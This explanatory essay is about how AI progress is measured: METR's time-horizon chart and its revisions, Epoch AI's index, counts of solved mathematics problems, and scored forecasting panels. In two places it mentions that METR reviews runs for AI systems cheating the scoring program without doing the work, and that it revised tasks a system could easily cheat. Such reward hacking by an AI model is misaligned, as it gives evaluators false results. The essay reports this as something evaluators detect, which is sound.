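Readers who compare Clark's and Zvi's accounts of the same week will find some of what each leaves out. But both expect AI to transform the world, so they may overlook the same things, such as a product that quietly failed or an office where nothing much changed.

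## Measuring AI progress over time

The blog posts that Willison and others wrote about o3 in December 2024 record how surprised people were. They are less useful for working out how much better o3 was than earlier models, or whether progress was speeding up. For that we need measurements made the same way for years, and AI is awkward to measure like this because the tests keep becoming too easy for new systems.

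### Why single tests make poor long records

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. It usually stays useful for only a short time. At first the tasks are too hard and every system scores near zero, but a few years later the best systems all score near the maximum and the benchmark can no longer distinguish them. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, OpenAI's score rose by only three points in the year after the o3 preview, but the cost per puzzle fell enormously, which a chart of scores would not show.

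Benchmarks also contain mistakes. If the answer key to a test of 100 questions is wrong in five places, a perfect system will score about 95, and one that scores 99 was probably trained on the key. This can happen without anyone cheating, because developers train models on huge numbers of web pages, some of which contain test questions. Part of a rise in scores may therefore come from memorized answers. Keeping the questions secret reduces leaks, but it also stops outsiders from finding the mistakes.

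In 2017 two projects began collecting scores from many benchmarks in one place. The Electronic Frontier Foundation published an online notebook of results from research papers, with charts that anyone could extend, but it soon went out of date. The AI Index, a Stanford University project with Jack Clark on its steering committee, issued its first report that November and became a regular publication. It also tracked measures such as the number of papers, course enrolments and investment in start-ups.

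The website Papers with Code, launched in 2018 and later owned by Meta, took over much of this work. It imported EFF's tables, and its users added results to thousands of leaderboards. Meta closed it in July 2025 with little warning. The site had published its data as files under an open licence, so copies of the results tables survive. But its pages disappeared, along with the community that added and corrected results. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, opened a replacement that listed popular papers and their code but did not continue the old leaderboards. The surviving files are good evidence of what researchers had reported up to the summer of 2025.

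### How METR measures a time horizon

To get round the short life of benchmarks, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, proposed measuring AI systems by their time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). A system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. With this measure, researchers can put a weak system from 2019 and a strong one from 2026 on the same chart, provided they can keep finding longer tasks.

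The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates with new measurements, describes how METR makes them.

METR times skilled contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, as they attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finished in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead.

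METR then gives an AI system the same instructions and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check for runs in which the system tricked the scoring program without doing the work. The whole process usually takes at least a week or two.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the system's success to the length of the task:

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *t* is the human time and *p* is the probability that the system succeeds. A higher *α* means a more capable system, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). At *p* = 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2^((*α* − 1.386)/*β*).

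Take an invented system with *α* = 4.2 and *β* = 0.6, and measure *t* in minutes:

| Human time for the task | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 512 minutes (8.5 hours) | 23% |
| 2,048 minutes (34 hours) | 8% |

Its 50% horizon is 128 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 26 minutes, so the same system can look about five times more capable depending on which figure someone quotes.

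METR's formula does not use release dates, so the rising line on its chart comes from the data, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean that it has a 50% chance on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

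### How revisions change the past

METR's first chart, in March 2025, showed the best systems' horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published that January, revised it. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a system could easily cheat. It also moved to different testing software, which made less difference. These were some of the results, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

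| AI system | First estimate | January 2026 estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

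After METR added tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose and its estimate for the first GPT-4 fell, although the AI systems themselves had not changed. GPT-5's horizon went from 26 times that of the first GPT-4 to 61 times, so progress since 2023 looked faster, with horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, and concedes that it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

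The starting date affects METR's doubling time even more than the revision does. With the new tasks, the same chart gives a doubling time of 196 days from 2019, 131 from 2023 and 89 from 2024, or annual growth of roughly 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold. A claim about "the METR trend" therefore needs a starting year as well as a version.

METR could re-estimate only 14 of the 33 AI systems it had measured before. It could not retest some of the others because their developers had withdrawn them, and retesting GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required substantial changes to the testing setup. The long-term trend therefore combines old estimates for those three with new ones for the rest.

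METR keeps a dated log of additions and corrections, which helps readers work out what the chart showed at a given time. On 3 March 2026, it recorded that it had fixed a mistake in regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The explanations on the same page are less up to date. This summer they still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, the first estimate, though the January revision had raised it to more than three and a half hours.

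News reports have also mixed up the versions. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 20 November 2026) and, two days later, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) both reported that the original plot had shown a doubling every four months. The original headline figure, published in March 2025, was seven months, although METR noted then that progress might have been faster in 2024. Four months is close to METR's later, revised estimate of the trend since 2023.

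### The latest values

The estimates have become less certain as AI systems have improved. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes the wide interval to the test suite, which had too few tasks beyond the model's ability to show where it would stop succeeding. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time.

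In April the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

On 20 November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's new task suite includes much longer tasks. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is not directly comparable with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, because METR changed the tasks in between.

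### Criticisms of the time horizon

The human times are an obvious weakness. In January 2026 METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to test how much errors in these times would matter. Allowing for uncertainty in the times made the confidence intervals 14% wider. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. None of these changes moved the doubling time by as much as 10%.

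The trend is less sensitive than the individual horizons to errors in the human times. Suppose every human time is too short by the same factor *k*. Since log₂(*kt*) = log₂ *k* + log₂ *t*, correcting the error shifts the whole curve sideways and multiplies every horizon by *k*. The ratio between any two horizons stays the same, and so does the doubling time. The error can distort the trend only if it varies with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, who finished them faster than typical contractors would have. METR would then have understated the length of the hardest tasks, and probably the pace of progress as well. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

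Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, question METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for an AI system by the same amount. They instead estimated the shape of the relationship from data on 26 AI systems, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For these systems, a task that takes a person 25 minutes was not much harder than one that takes 3. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their model was better than METR's at predicting results that had not been used to fit it. METR had also tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate one to each system and found no improvement.

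They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But their result makes it hard to interpret the chart's climb from a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Much of that climb crossed the flat region, where a small increase in ability produces a large increase in the horizon.

Other critics worry about how people interpret the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share it to suggest that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading on its own page, explaining that its timings are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of an employee who knows the project, and that real jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. In METR's first study, AI systems did worse on messier tasks. In a later one, they did much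 worse when METR judged the work as a whole than when it used automatic checks. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Readers sometimes ask METR for the horizon at a 99% success rate, since an employer may have little use for a system that fails half the time. METR replies that measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects the 99% trend to be similar because the 50% and 80% trends have been similar to each other. That is a reasonable claim about the pace of progress, but an employer still wouldn't know how long a task can be before the system becomes too unreliable to use.

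The November update partly addressed the complaint that METR's tasks are too tidy. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued that AI's effects will spread slowly, welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work was needed.

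Cotra, who now works at METR, doubts that the unit will still work for much longer tasks. One person has to fix a single bug from start to finish, because each step depends on the last, but a team would normally split up a project that would take one person a year. If AI systems can divide large projects into week-long parts and do each part, a horizon of two weeks might be enough for a project of any size. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they're working on. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, but the distinction between one long task and many short ones becomes less clear as tasks get longer.

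These objections weaken the individual horizon estimates more than the trend. The chart is good evidence that AI systems can now do much longer pieces of checkable software work than they used to, and that the pace has been faster since 2023. It can't show whether a particular new system's horizon is 12 hours or 30.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI deals with the short life of benchmarks by joining many of them together. Its Epoch Capabilities Index uses item-response theory, a family of methods that examiners developed to compare people who had taken different tests. In its simplest form the theory estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that

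ln[score / (1 − score)] = slope × (ability − difficulty).

This is close to METR's formula, but with an estimated difficulty in place of the logarithm of human time. Suppose that system A scores 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, while system B takes only the new one and scores 50%. A's scores show that the new benchmark is harder, and B's higher score on it shows that B is more capable than A. The method can therefore estimate how B would have done on the old benchmark. It can keep comparing systems as new benchmarks replace those that have become too easy, so long as some systems have taken both the old and the new.

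The index's units, however, have no meaning outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian contrast this with METR's chart, where an hour means an hour of a person's work. The index also estimates all its scores together, so adding a benchmark can change a system's score even if nobody has run that system again. It is still a useful check on METR's results because it covers more than software. Like METR's chart, it shows progress speeding up in early 2024, which makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks produced the faster pace.

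An overall score can hide differences between subjects. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Fable led by 167 to 164 on the software benchmarks, and Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics benchmarks.

A high score also doesn't guarantee good office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six AI systems on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

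### Counting solved mathematics problems

METR and Epoch AI publish results as AI systems come out. In mathematics, somebody had to reconstruct the record afterwards. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, an episode that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) named in *The Mathocalypse*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These events were plainly unusual, but judging how unusual required knowing how often famous problems had been solved before.

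djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on LessWrong dated 2 December, tried to answer this. The analysis ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, took the 100 most-discussed, and counted how many had been resolved and when. It found 32 resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

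If the earlier total was at most 31 over 34 years, mathematicians had been resolving fewer than one of these problems a year. Resolving 32 in half a year is at least 70 times as fast.

Using mentions in papers was a sensible way to judge which open problems mattered to mathematicians. Mathematicians name the problems they care about in their papers, and most did so long before anyone could know which ones AI would solve. Anyone listing great problems in December 2026 would find it hard not to favour those that had just made headlines. Researchers who studied the diplomatic cables of the 1970s, by contrast, struggled to find out what people at the time had considered important.

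Counting mentions doesn't remove hindsight completely. A famous solution leads to a burst of new papers, and if those count, solved problems will rank higher because they were solved. The count should therefore stop before the solutions began to appear. The count is also biased against problems from earlier decades. A problem that stayed open until 2026 had thirty more years to collect mentions as an open problem than one solved in 1996, and mathematicians publish far more papers now. Some problems that were among the most discussed of their time may therefore miss the top 100. The fairest test would rank the problems again for each year, using only papers published by then.

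Anyone counting solved problems must also decide what counts as solved. OpenAI's October release included a proof that the function in the Riemann hypothesis has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. This was a major advance but did not settle the hypothesis. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of its 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The total is therefore about 234 problems if only full solutions count, and about 335 if special cases are included.

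Related problems cause a similar difficulty, because a proof of one conjecture may settle several others, and a list that gives each its own entry will count one breakthrough more than once. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a rival ranking, groups closely related problems into families but may still rank a substantial part of a larger problem separately. It marks 243 of its 500 entries as open with subcases solved, so any total from that list would depend heavily on how one treats partial results.

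ProofAtlas ranks problems by importance rather than by mentions, combining pairwise comparisons made by several AI models. OpenAI's October results included 90 of ProofAtlas's top 500 problems, or 18%. That is not directly comparable with djbinder's 32%, which comes from a shorter list, a longer period and work by more than one company. The ProofAtlas edition is dated 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, so the results could have influenced the ranking. A reader could check by comparing it with an earlier edition, since ProofAtlas publishes the changes.

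Some of these choices could change the figure of 32 a lot, but they are very unlikely to make 2026 look ordinary. Even if a stricter judge struck out 27 of the 32, the remaining five in six months would still beat the old record for a full year. If half of the problems solved between 1992 and 2025 were missing from the ranking, the corrected rate would still be below two a year. The comparison with all 34 earlier years combined is less robust, because different rules could raise one total and lower the other.

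A fixed list of problems also includes the failures, which a list of successes leaves out. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. Nobody could work out either rate from the successful papers alone. A count of 100 problems chosen for their fame also includes the 68 that nobody had solved in those six months.

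djbinder's data also bear on the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that prove a conjecture false. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 78 of 372, in OpenAI's release. The two figures support each other less than they seem to, since many of the same results probably appear in both.

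None of these counts measures how much mathematicians have learned. Aaronson expects people to do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the 372 results, if and when they understand them. In a table of solved problems, a proof that experts have understood counts the same as one that only a computer has checked.

The Open Problems part of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* lists unsolved problems in advance, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. One of them asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check a proposed matrix at once, although finding one is hard. Because the list and the meaning of "solved" are set before anyone succeeds, nobody has to rebuild the record afterwards. However, the list can include only problems whose answers a program can test, which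 leaves out much of the mathematics that people mention most.

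## Forecasts registered by panels and scored from 2025

Epoch AI's list of unsolved problems sets out in advance what will count as a solution, and forecasting tournaments set out in advance how predictions will be judged. The organisers write the questions and the rules for resolving them, everybody answers by a closing date, and all the answers, including the wrong ones, stay in the record. None of the famous AI predictions of the 1960s came from a record like this. Since 2022, several groups of experts and forecasters have answered questions about AI in this way, and enough of the resolution dates have passed to compare the answers with events.

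### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were experts on these subjects. The rest were superforecasters, people selected for accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts give the two numbers the other way round.)

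Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated the questions again before everyone made new forecasts. The organisers rewarded accuracy and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

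By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred. The last two columns give Brier scores calculated from these probabilities, treating each result as a yes-or-no event that happened.

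| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Brier score, superforecasters | Brier score, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |

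AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, for a score of (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. The experts had given it 8.6%, for a score of (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. The worst possible score is 1, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Both groups did worse than 0.25 on all four tests.

The Brier score makes the two groups look closer on the olympiad than they were. The experts gave a gold medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, but their score was better by only 0.12 because both groups had put the chance close to zero. The ratio is more useful for judging which group understood AI better, and a ratio of 3.7 is modest evidence in favor of the experts. The ratios on the other three tests, between 2.2 and 3.5, also favor them. However, the four results are not independent evidence, because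 the same improvement in language models raised AI scores on all four tests.

Superforecasters had done badly on MATH before. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023 and found that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. Superforecasters working for the company Hypermind were furthest off. Steinhardt's forecasts were among the best calibrated, along with those of the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting site anyone can join.

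### How the two groups tied, and why simple rules did better

Despite their results on AI, the superforecasters were about as accurate overall as experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

One reason is that the questions covered much more than AI. The experts made bigger mistakes than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts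 more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Perhaps people who choose to work on a technology tend to expect a lot of it. If so, some of the AI experts' better scores may come from enthusiasm that happened to be right.

Averaging also hides large differences on a few questions. The experts' scores in the table are better by 0.24 on average. If four of the 38 questions had a gap that large, the superforecasters could offset it by scoring only 0.03 better on each of the other 34. The AI questions are therefore a better guide than the overall average to whom to believe about AI, though there are too few of them to measure anyone's skill well.

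Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not occur, or about quantities that change slowly. For example, always predicting that no nuclear weapon will be used scores very well in every year that none is used. A forecaster can beat that rule only by predicting the rare exception, and one who raises false alarms while trying will do worse than the rule.

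The institute put the same questions to educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile. The participants' combined forecast, the median of their answers, was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

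### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament's main subject was the risk of catastrophe by 2100, which nobody can score for a long time. The experts gave AI a much higher chance of causing human extinction than the superforecasters did, and months of debate hardly changed either group's views. The organisers had hoped that early results might show whose judgement to trust, but all the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks were close to zero. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ noticeably in their views.

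The test could easily have missed a real link between foresight about AI and beliefs about its dangers, because participants did not differ much in accuracy, few of the questions were about AI, and all of them came due within three years. For now, though, neither side can use its short-term record to argue that it is right about extinction.

More of the questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83. If he does not, both will score below 0.01, and the result will be almost no evidence of which group had the better view. Having one named person as the judge gives the question a clear answer, but participants had to forecast Bostrom's opinion as well as AI.

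### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In 2023, the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that recent language models had surprised most experts, and urged experts to register forecasts for 2024 and 2025. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI developments, surveyed 421 people on their forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI later analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

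AI Digest had found these people mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a representative sample. About three-quarters had worked or studied in AI, most of them for five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Such a group should have been more likely than most to expect too much of AI in 2025.

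| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
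| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost exactly right, but it combined two sets of forecasts that were both wrong. OpenAI announced o3, with its much higher score, on 20 December, while the survey was open. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. The accuracy of the combined forecast therefore depended partly on how many people happened to answer before the announcement and how many after.

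The Cybench forecast was the least accurate of those for benchmarks. Some people argued that its tasks were hard but did not look at the trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because these would suggest that their models could help attackers and would bring more scrutiny. This expectation was about companies' behaviour rather than their models' ability, and it was mistaken.

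Revenue was a bigger surprise. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August. Epoch AI estimates the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the corrected figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Its framework, published in 2023, rated the danger in four areas as low, medium, high or critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average about 0.26, which is no better than saying 50% each time. Respondents had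 doubted that a model could invent a truly new weapon, and they may well have been right. But a model could also reach the high rating by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training.

The fourth area was persuasion, and the median respondent gave a 40% chance of a higher rating. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so nobody can score that forecast. Resolution rules can fail this way whenever they depend on a document that an interested party controls. Question writers can reduce the risk by naming a second source or stating at the start what happens if the first one changes. OSWorld had a milder version of the same problem. An update in July 2025 changed most of its tasks, so the final score was not for quite the same test that people had forecast.

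Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the right answer. About 86% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and OSWorld did, compared with 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. These results are respectable, although each percentage depends on a single outcome shared by all the respondents. Forecasts collected by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini look much worse. He asked people for ranges that were 90% likely to contain the right answers to questions about AI in 2027. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, he pointed out that many people were clearly overconfident, even before the answers were known. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them.

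Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected them later, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Those who expected them later did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. As in the 2022 tournament, one to three years of scores could not settle the longer-term disagreement.

### The LEAP panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as an attempt to map the full range of expert and public views. The panel's 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

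Unlike earlier comparisons, this design lets researchers compare economists' and engineers' answers to the same question and follow how people change their minds. It also let the institute test some stereotypes about professions. *Introducing LEAP* reports that economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts as groups. Only 7.8% of the comparisons between them showed a significant difference, against about 5% expected by chance. The large disagreements were between individuals in the same profession.

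The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons. Superforecasters' predictions were indistinguishable from the experts' in 69%, and where the two differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. All three groups expected far less than the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027.

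An early report of the panel's results wrongly stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI would outdo any human software engineer and develop cures for cancer. The survey had actually asked what percentage of the panel's members would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match to reality. Someone who was sure that the scenario would not happen, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose it anyway, would have answered 25%. Readers pointed this out on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the institute corrected its report and the post in November 2025. An automatic summary under the post still says that experts assign "only a 23% chance" to rapid progress.

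The panel answered some of its questions again in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters both raised their forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040. On a ten-point scale of a technology's importance, superforecasters' forecasts rose by 0.39 points and experts' by 0.20, though most individuals hardly changed theirs.

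In the same survey, people forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. In less than three weeks, the best published figure had risen by most of what people expected over eight months, though AI may have reached that level before METR measured it.

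This time, superforecasters expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours sooner than experts or the public did. Their median forecast was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Their low forecasts in 2022 therefore probably reflected what they knew about AI then more than a permanent habit of expecting little to change.

### Forecasts of a great mathematical result

The worst forecasts were about mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In November Claude models helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

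In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median estimate was about 2054. AI solved such a problem less than two years after the survey.

That gap is striking, but a median date is hard to score because it gives only the year by which respondents thought the event as likely as not, and not how likely they thought it was by 2026. Suppose someone believed that the chance was the same every year and that the event had a 50% chance of happening within thirty years. That person would have given it about a 4% chance of happening by September 2026. Their Brier score would be 0.92, which is terrible but not much worse than the score for a forecast of 10%.

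The 2054 figure may not be any one researcher's answer. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that in earlier rounds of the same series, each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, then combined the curves. Both steps involve choices that can change the result.

The wording of a question can matter even more. In the previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. When researchers were asked instead about the full automation of every occupation, which is nearly the same question, the median was 69 years later. A median from one wording is therefore weak evidence of what researchers as a whole believe.

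The December 2024 survey was also published late. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked other forum users for recent figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that the 2024 results were still to come. The report seems to have come out only in September 2026, the month OpenAI solved the fluid problem. Its forecasts can still be used to judge who foresaw what, because they are dated, but they came out too late to help anyone plan for 2025 or 2026.

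The LEAP experts answered a similar question in August and September 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less.

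Many panelists who gave high chances pointed to a remark in January 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Some also cited the gold medal at the olympiad. Those who gave low chances replied that olympiad problems are meant for talented teenagers to solve in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas Millennium problems need deep new concepts. One expert quoted the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them. Several people thought that AI would first need an entirely new design.

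Hassabis was wrong about which company would do it, and his date was about two months too early. The argument that the olympiad was a poor guide to research mathematics was reasonable in 2025, but it led to the wrong conclusion.

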